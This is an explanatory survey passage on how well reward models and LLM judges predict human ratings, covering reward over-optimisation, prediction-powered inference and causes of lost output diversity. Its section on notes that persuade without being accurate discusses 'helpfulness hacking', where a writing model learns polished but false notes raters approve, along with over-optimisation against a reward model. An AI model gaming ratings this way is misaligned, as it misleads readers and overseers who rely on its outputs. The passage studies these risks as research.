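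Unlike riddles, many requests to chatbots have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings for open-ended requests, such as a metaphor about time. For each of 50 requests, people scored 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers. Twenty-five people judged each answer and each pair, giving 18,750 scores and 12,500 comparisons. Many older datasets have three raters per item, which makes it hard to tell a real split from one odd vote.

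Jiang and colleagues then correlated the ratings with the scores of six reward models, several LLM judges and 56 ordinary language models. They derived each ordinary model's score from the probability it assigned to the answer. The table gives the correlations for four reward models on all 500 pairs, on the 325 pairs that most people considered similar in quality, and on the 325 pairs on which people disagreed most.

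| Reward model | All pairs | Most similar pairs | Most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Skywork 27B (first version) | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o's correlation as a judge fell less, from 0.24 to 0.20 on the similar pairs. Although the 56 ordinary language models were not trained to score answers, all of them had higher correlations on the full set than five of the six reward models.

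The falling correlations do not establish that the predictors make larger errors on close calls, although Jiang and colleagues interpret them as a failure to handle close or contested answers. Some of the fall is arithmetic, because a correlation drops when the things being compared become more alike, even if the predictor's typical error stays the same. If the differences in human ratings follow a bell curve, keeping only the middle 60% is enough to lower a correlation from 0.40 to about 0.20. The Tulu model scored 0.205 on the 60% of pairs that people found most similar. The match is only suggestive, because the researchers selected pairs by how many people called them similar, which restricts the rating differences less strictly.

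Either way, selection and reward training amplify small gaps in predicted score, which is a problem for developers because the gaps between similar answers contain little information about what people prefer.

This experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. The newer tests modify its conclusion more than they overturn it. Strong current models often match human annotators on average, but the riddle judges still underrated valid but unusual answers.

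### From past texts to optimised texts

None of these tests use texts selected or written to score well with the predictor. Once a writing model trains against a predictor (then called a reward model), its texts become less like those the predictor learned from. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward model must then extrapolate to unfamiliar text, and that even small changes of wording can shift its score substantially.

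Even without such a shift, the draft with the highest predicted score tends to be worse than predicted. Suppose a predicted score is the true rating plus an independent error, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 drafts will have an average predicted score of about 3.5 but an average true rating of about 1.8. The prediction is too high, but the draft is still much better than a typical one. Optimisation makes texts worse only if the errors grow as the texts become more unusual.

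Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this in 2022. They let a large reward model stand in for human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised texts against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, reached a peak and then often fell. This is reward over-optimisation. For best-of-n selection, they described the true improvement with the curve

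improvement = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The improvement peaks at d = a/2b and has disappeared at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it. Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. The Community Writer takes at most three drafts from each of its models, and choosing the best of three gives a d of 0.66. Supernotes chooses the best of 100, which gives a d of 1.90. Selecting from a few drafts is therefore mild optimisation, whereas reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model. The constants depend on the predictor, so a developer cannot use the curve to work out how far it is safe to optimise for Community Notes.

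In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of short stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to determine which story in each pair they preferred. On 2,480 newer pairs, the best reward model picked the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best LLM judge. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the story the reward model ranked first with the one it ranked last. People chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

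The two percentages measure different things, because the Reddit test used the combined votes of many readers and left out pairs with similar totals, while 56.4% is a share of individual choices. The 64 stories probably also differed less than stories by different people. But a useful predictor should clearly separate its favourite story from the one it ranked last. The experiment confirms that accuracy on past human writing can greatly overstate a predictor's value for choosing among a model's drafts. It does not show the later fall in Gao's curve, because the researchers did not vary how strongly they selected or train a writer on the scores.

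### Notes that persuade without being accurate

Over-optimisation concerns the gap between predicted and actual ratings. Li and colleagues also worry that actual ratings can differ from the truth. They warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that raters approve even though the facts are wrong. Better models could make this worse, because they could assemble impressive evidence for almost any claim.

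Even a perfect predictor of ratings would offer no protection against false notes that raters find persuasive. If raters approved a persuasive but false note 60% of the time and a dry but accurate one 50% of the time, the predictor would correctly score the false note higher, and training would favour it. Bridging helps when the falsehood appeals to one side, because the other side has a reason to check it. It helps much less when the error is politically neutral, such as a wrong date for a photograph, and both sides trust the citation.

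Tests against human labels also cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in theirs. A predictor could therefore score very well because it had learned which mistakes people overlook.

Li and colleagues present helpfulness hacking as a risk but do not measure it. The riddle study is partly comparable, since its two judges were most lenient towards the strongest models. Together they accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. People caught errors that the judges missed, which supports having people review what a predictor approves. The study doesn't show how often people themselves approve a well-written falsehood. To measure that for Community Notes, researchers would need to check the facts in notes independently of their ratings, and compare notes written before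 and after a writer was trained on those ratings.

### What fresh ratings can correct

The natural response to over-optimisation is to keep collecting ratings. When a writing model finds a style that the predictor overrates, people give the new texts lower ratings, and the developer retrains the predictor on those ratings. Li and colleagues envisage such a cycle. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that they had updated a reward model and the chatbot trained on it roughly every week with new human feedback, and that this improved both. Their measure of success was again what people preferred, so the result does not show whether this solves the accuracy problem.

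In X's Collaborative Notes feature, volunteers can suggest changes to Grok's draft as they rate it, and the system may then publish a revision. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts from the feature's first three months. Helpfulness scores generally rose with revision, though rarely at every step. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim brought the largest gains, so volunteers evidently knew things that the drafting model had missed. But the analysis of which suggestions helped uses only 285 revisions and has no randomised comparison. The study shows that new feedback contains useful information. Because the system revised the text without retraining a predictor, the study does not show that retraining would keep a predictor accurate when a writer optimises against it.

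Retraining also doesn't correct the error when a screen wrongly discards a draft, because discarded drafts never get a rating. A screen that shared the riddle judges' bias against unusual answers could keep that bias through many rounds of retraining. To correct it, the developer would have to send raters some drafts that the screen would otherwise discard.

When raters approve a false note, retraining makes the problem worse because the model learns from that note as an example of what to write. Corrections must come from something other than the usual ratings, such as a check of the cited sources or a rater with specialist knowledge. Even ordinary ratings are scarce. The researchers identify the small number of participating raters as a main reason that collaborative notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone.

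## How many human ratings a model's predictions can save

Model predictions can reduce the number of human ratings needed for an estimate. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an AI writer's notes people would rate helpful. People have rated 100 notes drawn at random, and a model has predicted the ratings for those 100 and for 10,000 others. The developer could average only the ratings or only the predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to use both that remains valid even if the predictions are poor.

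### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference averages the predictions over the many unrated items and then subtracts the average error on the items that people rated:

estimate = average prediction − average of (prediction − rating)

In the example, suppose the model calls 70% of the 10,000 unrated notes helpful. Of the 100 rated notes, it calls 72 helpful and people call 60 helpful, so it overrates by 12 points and the corrected estimate is 58%. The width of the confidence interval depends on how often the model and people disagree. Here they disagree on 20 of the rated notes, 16 that only the model called helpful and four that only people did.

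| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human ratings alone | 60.0% | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 10,000 predictions, uncorrected | 70.0% | 69.1% to 70.9% |
| Predictions with the correction | 58.0% | 49.5% to 66.5% |
| Predictions with a weighted correction | 58.7% | 50.9% to 66.6% |

The uncorrected predictions give by far the narrowest interval, but their estimate of 70.0% lies just outside the range that the human ratings support. Ten thousand predictions measure the model's average verdict very precisely, but that average can differ from people's. Adding another 90,000 predictions would narrow the interval further without correcting the estimate.

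The correction requires the rated notes to be a random sample of the notes being studied. Volunteers on X choose which notes to rate, so their existing ratings would need adjustment first. The model also must not be trained on the 100 ratings used to measure its error, or it will look more accurate than it is. When the same few ratings are needed for both training and measuring error, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, train several versions of the model, each on part of the ratings, and measure each version's error on the rest.

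### How much the predictions add

The simple correction can make the estimate less precise than one from the human ratings alone, because the measured error is itself uncertain. If predictions and ratings have equal variance, the correction helps only when their correlation is above 0.5. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight, λ, that shrinks when they are poor.

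The gain is easy to derive if there are so many predictions that the model's overall average, μ_f, is known exactly. Let Ȳ be the average rating and f̄ the average prediction on the n rated notes. The weighted estimate is

estimate = Ȳ − λ(f̄ − μ_f)

If the model scores the rated notes above its usual average, the sample probably contains better notes than usual, so the estimate moves down. Its variance is

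(σ_Y² − 2λ·Cov + λ²·σ_f²) / n

where σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of single ratings and predictions, and Cov is their covariance. This is smallest at λ = Cov/σ_f², where it equals

σ_Y²·(1 − ρ²) / n

and ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. Human ratings alone have a variance of σ_Y²/n, so n ratings with predictions are as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) without them.

| Correlation (ρ) | What 100 human ratings are worth | Ratings needed for the precision of 100 |
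|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 19 |

In the example, ρ is 0.58, so the 100 ratings are worth about 150 with the best weight and about 128 with the simple correction.

The gain is smaller when the number of predictions is limited. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) accounts for this by replacing ρ² with ρ²(1 − n/N), where n is the number of items with human ratings and N is the total number of items. At ρ² = 0.4, human ratings of 30 out of 300 items are worth 47 ratings without predictions. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge below 0.2, where the gain can be as low as 6%.

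Many predictors of preference would fail that test. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's choices between two answers 68.34% of the time. If each answer wins about half the comparisons, this is a correlation of 0.37, so 100 human choices combined with GPT-5.2's predictions are as informative as about 116 human choices alone. To improve on this, the paper trains a classifier to recognise the comparisons on which GPT-5.2 is likely to agree with people, and uses GPT-5.2's judgments only on those.

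Disagreement among people also limits how many ratings a model can save, however good it is. Suppose 80% of people find half of the notes helpful, 40% find the other half helpful, and a model predicts these shares exactly. Its correlation with single ratings is only 0.41, because it can't predict which person will rate which note. With its predictions, 100 ratings, one per note, would give an average as precise as 120 ratings alone. Predictions therefore save the fewest ratings on divisive material, and the errors that models make there reduce the savings further.

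### The factor-of-two limit

Developers often use an existing language model to judge a newer one, which may be better than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the newer model is better, the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

Each of the evaluated model's answers is either right or wrong, and b is the share that are right. The judge marks every answer, and experts mark a random sample. The judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. The estimate of b must be unbiased and may use only the marks, not the content of the questions.

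In the first part of the proof, Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method beats the weighted correction. So 100 expert labels combined with the model's predictions can never be worth more than 100/(1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. In the second part, they show that ρ² cannot exceed one half.

A version of their argument for judges that give probabilities is short enough to follow here. Let the judge give each answer a probability g of being right, and let these probabilities be calibrated, so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. For such answers, the average squared error of g is g(1 − g). The average probability that the judge puts on the wrong verdict is 2g(1 − g), exactly twice as much. The judge's squared error is therefore half its error rate. By assumption its error rate is at least the model's,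 1 − b, so its squared error is at least (1 − b)/2. For a calibrated judge,

ρ² = 1 − (squared error) / (b(1 − b)) ≤ 1 − 1/(2b)

This makes 100 labels worth at most 200 × b, which is always less than 200. The same bound applies to a judge that outputs only "right" or "wrong", because we can replace each verdict with the share of answers given that verdict that are actually right.

For example, a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. The judge catches all ten mistakes but also rejects ten right answers, so it is 90% accurate too. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels are worth 180 without the judge. If the model instead gets right every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong, the judge catches none of its mistakes, and 100 labels are worth at most 112.5.

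Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and was often well below that. The theorem also holds for newer models because it depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model it evaluates.

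### When the limit does not apply

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates can save more expert labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised evaluator. The proof also assumes that experts label a random sample. Choosing the sample better can help, but when Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects, reductions above a factor of two within a subject were still rare.

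The same limit can apply to predicting ratings, even though a note has no right answer for a judge to know. b is also the accuracy of marking every answer "right" without reading it, so the limit holds for any yes-or-no outcome if the predictor is no more accurate than always guessing the more common result. If 10% of notes reach Helpful status, guessing "not Helpful" every time is 90% accurate. A predictor of status would have to be more than 90% accurate before its predictions could make 100 human verdicts worth more than 180.

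### What goes wrong without the correction

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula showing that a model's bias usually depends on what it rates. The bias can therefore distort a developer's comparison of two writers, which a constant bias would not do. The model in the opening example approved 93% of the notes that people liked and 40% of those they did not. If people liked 60% of one writer's notes and 80% of another's, the model would approve 72% and 83%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 11, even though the model's error rates are the same for both writers.

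Uncorrected scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and five others right, while model B gets those 80 and 15 others right. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the judge counts it as right. Model A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes and scores 95, while model B shares only five and scores 85, although it is more accurate.

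Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can be off by 15 points in either direction, so its ranking of two models is certain only if they differ by more than 30 points.

Arawjo gives an example using 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had given all four topics nearly the same average score. Six language models then scored the essays, and their combined scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". In a standard test, the difference between topics was highly significant for the models' scores (p = 0.0002) but not significant for the human scores (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. After correction with 30 human scores per topic, the difference in the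 models' scores was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a more consistent judge has less random noise to hide a small bias. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines still treat the judge's verdicts as correct or adjust them by rules of thumb.

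Uncorrected labels are less risky when they only train another model and people then check the result. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers for hate speech on TikTok. For three of the four base models, the classifier trained on about 25,000 labels from a language model did better than the one trained on a human-labelled set. The machine labels cost less than $100, and the human labels cost between $100 and $400.

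### Sending uncertain items to people

Many labelling projects need a label for every item, not just an average. The usual way to save human effort is to have a model label everything and people relabel the items whose labels seem unreliable. Projects can find those items using the model's stated confidence or, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes, a second model trained to predict the first one's errors. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead uses disagreement between independent models, which would have worked for the riddle judges because they disagreed on the same items as people did.

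Reported savings vary widely. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites 2021 work by Wang and colleagues that cut costs by 50% to 96%. Ahmed and colleagues, cited in *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), found in 2025 that models could do 9% to 33% of the labelling in software engineering research without a statistically significant change in agreement between raters. These percentages are not comparable with the gains from prediction-powered inference, because they reflect labels that people no longer supply, and the machine labels that replace them still contain errors.

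Suppose a model labels 1,000 notes as helpful or unhelpful. It has high confidence on 800 and gets 5% of them wrong, and it has low confidence on 200 and gets 40% of them wrong. If people rate the 200 low-confidence notes correctly, the model saves four-fifths of the ratings and leaves 40 wrong labels. That may be acceptable if the goal is a list of labels. But if all 40 errors are unhelpful notes labeled helpful, the estimated share of helpful notes is four percentage points too high, and nobody will notice because nobody has rated the high-confidence notes.

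A developer can keep the average unbiased by giving every note a known chance of going to a person and dividing each measured error by that chance. With 100 ratings available, the most precise plan in this example assigns 41 to notes with uncertain predictions and 59 to notes with confident ones. The confident group gets more ratings because it has four times as many notes, although each note in the uncertain group is about three times as likely to be rated. If the predictions are too high as often as they are too low, the estimate is as precise as one from about 130 ratings assigned at random.

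The advantage over random sampling comes entirely from differences in the model's error rate across items. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) lists these differences as one of three conditions for success, along with the cheap rater's overall error and the variability of the expensive rater's scores. A developer has no reason to depart from random sampling if the model is equally unreliable on every item or can't identify where it is unreliable.

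People should also rate without seeing the model's prediction. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a 2025 study by Schroeder and colleagues in which annotators who saw a model's labels tended to defer to them and became more confident but no faster. Ratings collected this way would understate the model's errors.

### From an average to a verdict

Correcting the average does little to help Community Notes decide about individual notes. In the opening example, the developer learns that the model overrates notes by 12 points on average. Subtracting 12 points from every prediction corrects the average, but it leaves the notes in the same order and does not identify which approvals were mistaken.

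In principle, X could apply the same method within a single note, with raters in place of notes. The network behind Supernotes predicts how each rater would judge a note, and the first real ratings would show how far off those predictions are. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to regression coefficients, and a note's helpfulness score is a regression coefficient if the raters' viewpoints are treated as known. If predicted and real ratings had a correlation of 0.7, five real ratings combined with the predictions would be about as informative as ten real ratings alone, and ten is the minimum for a Helpful status.

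Such a gain is unlikely for three reasons. The first five volunteers to rate a note are not a random sample of raters. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels, because an error measured on so few is too uncertain. The correlation within one note is probably well below 0.7, since much of what a predictor learns is which notes are good, which doesn't help it predict how raters of the same note will differ.

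The method is better suited to questions about many notes, such as whether a new version of an AI writer does better than the old one, or how many good drafts a screen discards. Predictions would probably save few ratings on the second question, because the discarded drafts all have low predicted scores. Scores that vary so little are likely to correlate only weakly with what people think of the drafts.

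## What causes the measured loss of diversity

Language models usually give less varied answers after post-training, and researchers disagree about which part of it is responsible. Using human ratings to correct an average prediction does not keep a writing model's output varied.

Training for a particular use normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers then use ratings, either through a reward model or directly through DPO. Diversity could fall for several reasons, which lead to different predictions: the example answers are alike, raters prefer familiar text, the reward model misjudges what raters prefer, or the training objective turns small differences in score into large differences in probability.

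| Possible cause | When the output would narrow | Would separately trained models settle on the same answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar examples in supervised fine-tuning | Before anyone uses ratings | Yes, if the examples come from the same sources |
| Raters' taste for familiar text | During training on ratings, even with a perfect reward model | Yes, if the raters share the taste |
| Errors of the reward model | During training on its scores | Only if the reward models share the errors |
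| The training objective | During training on any unequal scores | Only if the scores favour the same answers |

The causes can also combine, since the objective amplifies any slight preference in raters' judgments or reward models' scores. A more accurate predictor would remove only the narrowing that comes from its errors, so how much developers can gain from better predictions depends on how much of the narrowing those errors cause, which is disputed.

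### Diversity before and after training on ratings

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained one copy further by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had learned from about 64,000 human choices between summaries. A third system used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, without training it further.

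For each of 500 posts, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries from a model and measured their diversity in three ways. The first was distinct-n, corrected for length, and the second was the distance between embeddings. The third used a model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and treated more contradictions among the summaries as more diversity. They also applied all three measures to summaries of different posts.

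When the models summarised the same post repeatedly, their summaries varied much less in wording and meaning after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone. The measure based on contradictions showed no meaningful difference. Across different posts, the gap in wording and meaning was much smaller but did not disappear. OPT, another family of Meta models, showed the same pattern at several sizes. Because reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, the further loss of diversity must come from the training on ratings. But the comparison does not show whether the raters, the reward model or the objective caused it.

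The best-of-16 system used the same reward model to pick its summaries, yet its summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's. The reward model's preferences alone therefore do not explain why summaries of different posts grew more alike. However, picking from 16 drafts is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 from the starting model. The comparison also gives little evidence about repeated summaries of one post, where diversity fell more.

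Kirk and colleagues also increased the weight of the KL penalty to see whether the model would regain diversity while losing some quality. Quality fell as expected, but so did diversity among summaries of the same post. According to the formula for the ideal solution, diversity should rise, because a heavy enough penalty should return the model to its more varied starting version. Real training evidently does not always reach that solution, so a developer cannot rely on a heavier penalty to keep the output varied.

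In their first tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that their measures suit only short texts. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuned model was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already trained on human ratings. The fine-tuned model's answers may therefore have lacked diversity even before its own training on ratings.

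The measured loss of diversity also depends on the choice of measure. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separately measures how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next word and how varied its finished texts are. It reports that fine-tuning and reward training affect the two differently.

### Narrowing before any ratings

Kirk and colleagues started their comparison after fine-tuning, so they would not have measured any diversity lost during fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) started from the pretrained model in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. Each version had 7 billion parameters, and they sampled 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks.

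Two lines of the model family, Think and Instruct, went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives each stage's effect on the average distance between answers, in percentage points of the pretrained model's diversity.

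| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full lines, fine-tuning accounts for more of the loss than any later stage. The Think models were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples generated by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and was fine-tuned further on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored part of the lost diversity. Fine-tuning can therefore also increase diversity.

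How much of the loss is attributed to a training stage depends partly on its place in the sequence, because a stage cannot remove diversity that earlier stages have already removed. Karouzos and colleagues use this to explain why DPO had so little effect on the Think models. But even as a proportion of the diversity that remained, DPO removed less in the Think line (about a tenth) than in the Instruct line (over a third). The two lines also used different preference data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the earlier stage from the effect of those data.

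The Olmo results are strong evidence that a model can lose diversity without learning from ratings, but weak evidence about reward models. Olmo's developers made most of the preference pairs by matching a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and GPT models judged others. In reinforcement learning, the reward came from software that checked the answers, and there was no KL penalty. Unlike a model that predicts helpfulness, this kind of check gives many answers the same score, so the small losses of diversity in the RL-Zero models do not show that training on predicted ratings would cause losses as small.

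The effects of examples and ratings are also hard to separate, even though Olmo learned from them in different stages. The models that wrote Olmo's examples had been through their own reward training, and some had learned from human ratings. Those ratings could have made the models' answers less diverse, and Olmo's too when it learned to imitate them.

### How much of the loss is the removal of mistakes

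A pretrained model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recalculated diversity using only correct answers, on tasks where software can check correctness. They found that 83% of the diversity loss remained for instructions with strict format rules, between 57% and 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems, and less than 10% for another. Most of the loss on that last set came from the disappearance of faulty programs.

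No such check exists for stories or contested questions. The trained models' stories were 63% less diverse than the pretrained model's, yet an LLM judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed moral and political topics, the Think models lost 78% of the original diversity. That figure doesn't measure how many viewpoints disappeared. The Think models' answers still often contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of positions or just inconsistency.

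Unlike the Reddit summaries, Olmo's answers lost diversity mainly in meaning. The number of effectively different answers among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of words and phrases stayed stable or rose. In the Think models' stories, the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

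### Comparing models with people

Both experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself. A pretrained model may not be the right standard, since its answers could be more varied than people's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses human answers as the standard instead.

The measure of diversity is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. Suppose 50% of people choose one answer to a survey question, 30% another and 20% a third. The collision probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that gives the same answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time has a collision probability of 0.665, which is 1.75 times the human figure, so its answers are too uniform. A model that chooses evenly among the three has 0.88 times the human figure, so its answers are too diverse.

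Skobelev and colleagues tested four small Gemma and Qwen models on three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where a ratio above 1 means the model's answers varied less than people's. On programming problems, where diversity was measured by comparing the structure of pairs of solutions, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than human programmers. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, the ratios moved towards 1, whether they had started above or below it.

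They also prove a limit on how far a well-trained model can be from the human figure. If p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where C is the collision probability. The proof considers pairs of independent answers. Whether a pair collides is a yes-or-no outcome, so its probability cannot differ between people and the model by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. Total variation is the largest gap in probability that two distributions can give any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. For independent pairs, this divergence is twice that for single answers, which gives the formula. In the example of the overly uniform model, the KL divergence is 0.25, so the difference can be at most 0.50. It is actually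 0.285.

Fine-tuning thus moves a model towards the diversity of its examples. This fits the Olmo results well, because even two million examples are less varied when they come from only two models than the answers of thousands of survey respondents. As Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not extend to reward training, because the optimum of reward training can be narrower than the human distribution, and more data would not correct that. Their starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment does not show why most of them were too uniform to begin with.

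### When the training data favour one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026) deliberately trained models on one-sided data. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained separate copies of a model towards each side of six values. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama.

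All three methods made the favoured side increasingly dominant. With fine-tuning, the models chose it on nearly all new questions well before finishing one pass through the training data. The effect carried over to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words. One view can therefore become dominant without a reward model or a preference between two answers.

A model trained on one side's answers unsurprisingly gives those answers. But when Dierking and colleagues told the models to answer from the opposite side, the models became worse at this as training continued. In most of the failures, they could no longer identify which of two answers matched the other side's view. Further training on that identification task alone restored much of their ability to answer from the opposite side, though they still mostly gave the favoured side's answers when nobody asked for another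 view. Counting default answers can therefore miss a second loss of diversity, in the views a model can express on request.

Weakening the KL penalty made the models harder to steer, as the formula implies. This seems to conflict with the summarisation experiment, where a stronger penalty reduced diversity. Differences in training may explain this. With only two possible answers, Dierking and colleagues could calculate the reinforcement learning objective exactly, whereas Kirk and colleagues had to estimate it from sampled summaries. If so, the objective narrows output as the theory describes, and in ordinary training, sampling and optimisation errors narrow it further.

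### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of diversity to human annotators. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, in line with findings from cognitive psychology. They tested for this preference on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated chatbot answers, using 6,874 pairs of answers, according to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses*. According to Skobelev and colleagues, annotators tended to favour the answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability, even when the two answers were equally correct.

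If this is right, a perfect reward model would not prevent the output from narrowing, because it would reproduce the raters' taste accurately. The formula for the ideal solution shows how. Suppose the score of a text y includes a bonus for familiarity of α × log π_ref(y), where π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it. Take two texts that are otherwise equally good. Without the bonus, training leaves the odds between them unchanged. With it,

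final odds = (starting odds)^(1 + α/β)

If the starting model writes one text twice as often as the other and α is 0.1, the bonus gives the familiar text a lead of only 0.07 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose it 52% of the time. Training raises the odds in its favour from 2:1 to 4:1 at β = 0.1, and to 2,048:1 at β = 0.01. A preference too weak for any rater to notice could therefore have a large effect.

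The evidence that raters prefer familiar text is inconclusive. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a pretrained model may assign higher probability to clear sentences than to clumsy ones. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text would then be a reasonable preference for better writing. The theory also can't explain the Olmo results on its own, because most of the loss occurred before any preference data was used. Raters could have contributed to that loss only indirectly, through the models that generated the training examples.

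If Community Notes raters on both political sides share the preference for familiar wording, the bridging algorithm counts it as helpfulness, and RLCF would pass it on to the writing model.

Reward model errors are the least directly supported of the four causes. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the mismatch they found between reward models' scores and people's ratings leads writing models to overvalue one of several equally good answers. But they did not train a writing model on those scores, so their experiment does not show how much such errors reduce diversity.

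### Why different models give similar answers

Errors of this kind also fail to explain why different models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and found that answers were similar both within each model and between models. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when asked to describe an iPhone case, and two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

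These models come from different companies, so they cannot all have trained on one predictor of ratings. If each company's reward model made unrelated errors, each model would repeat itself, but the models would differ more from one another. Their shared answers must therefore come from something they have in common. They might have learned from the same web pages, from text written by one another, or from raters with similar tastes. Olmo's examples came from Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, which shows how the habits of one company's models can pass into another developer's model. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possibilities but do not settle on a cause.

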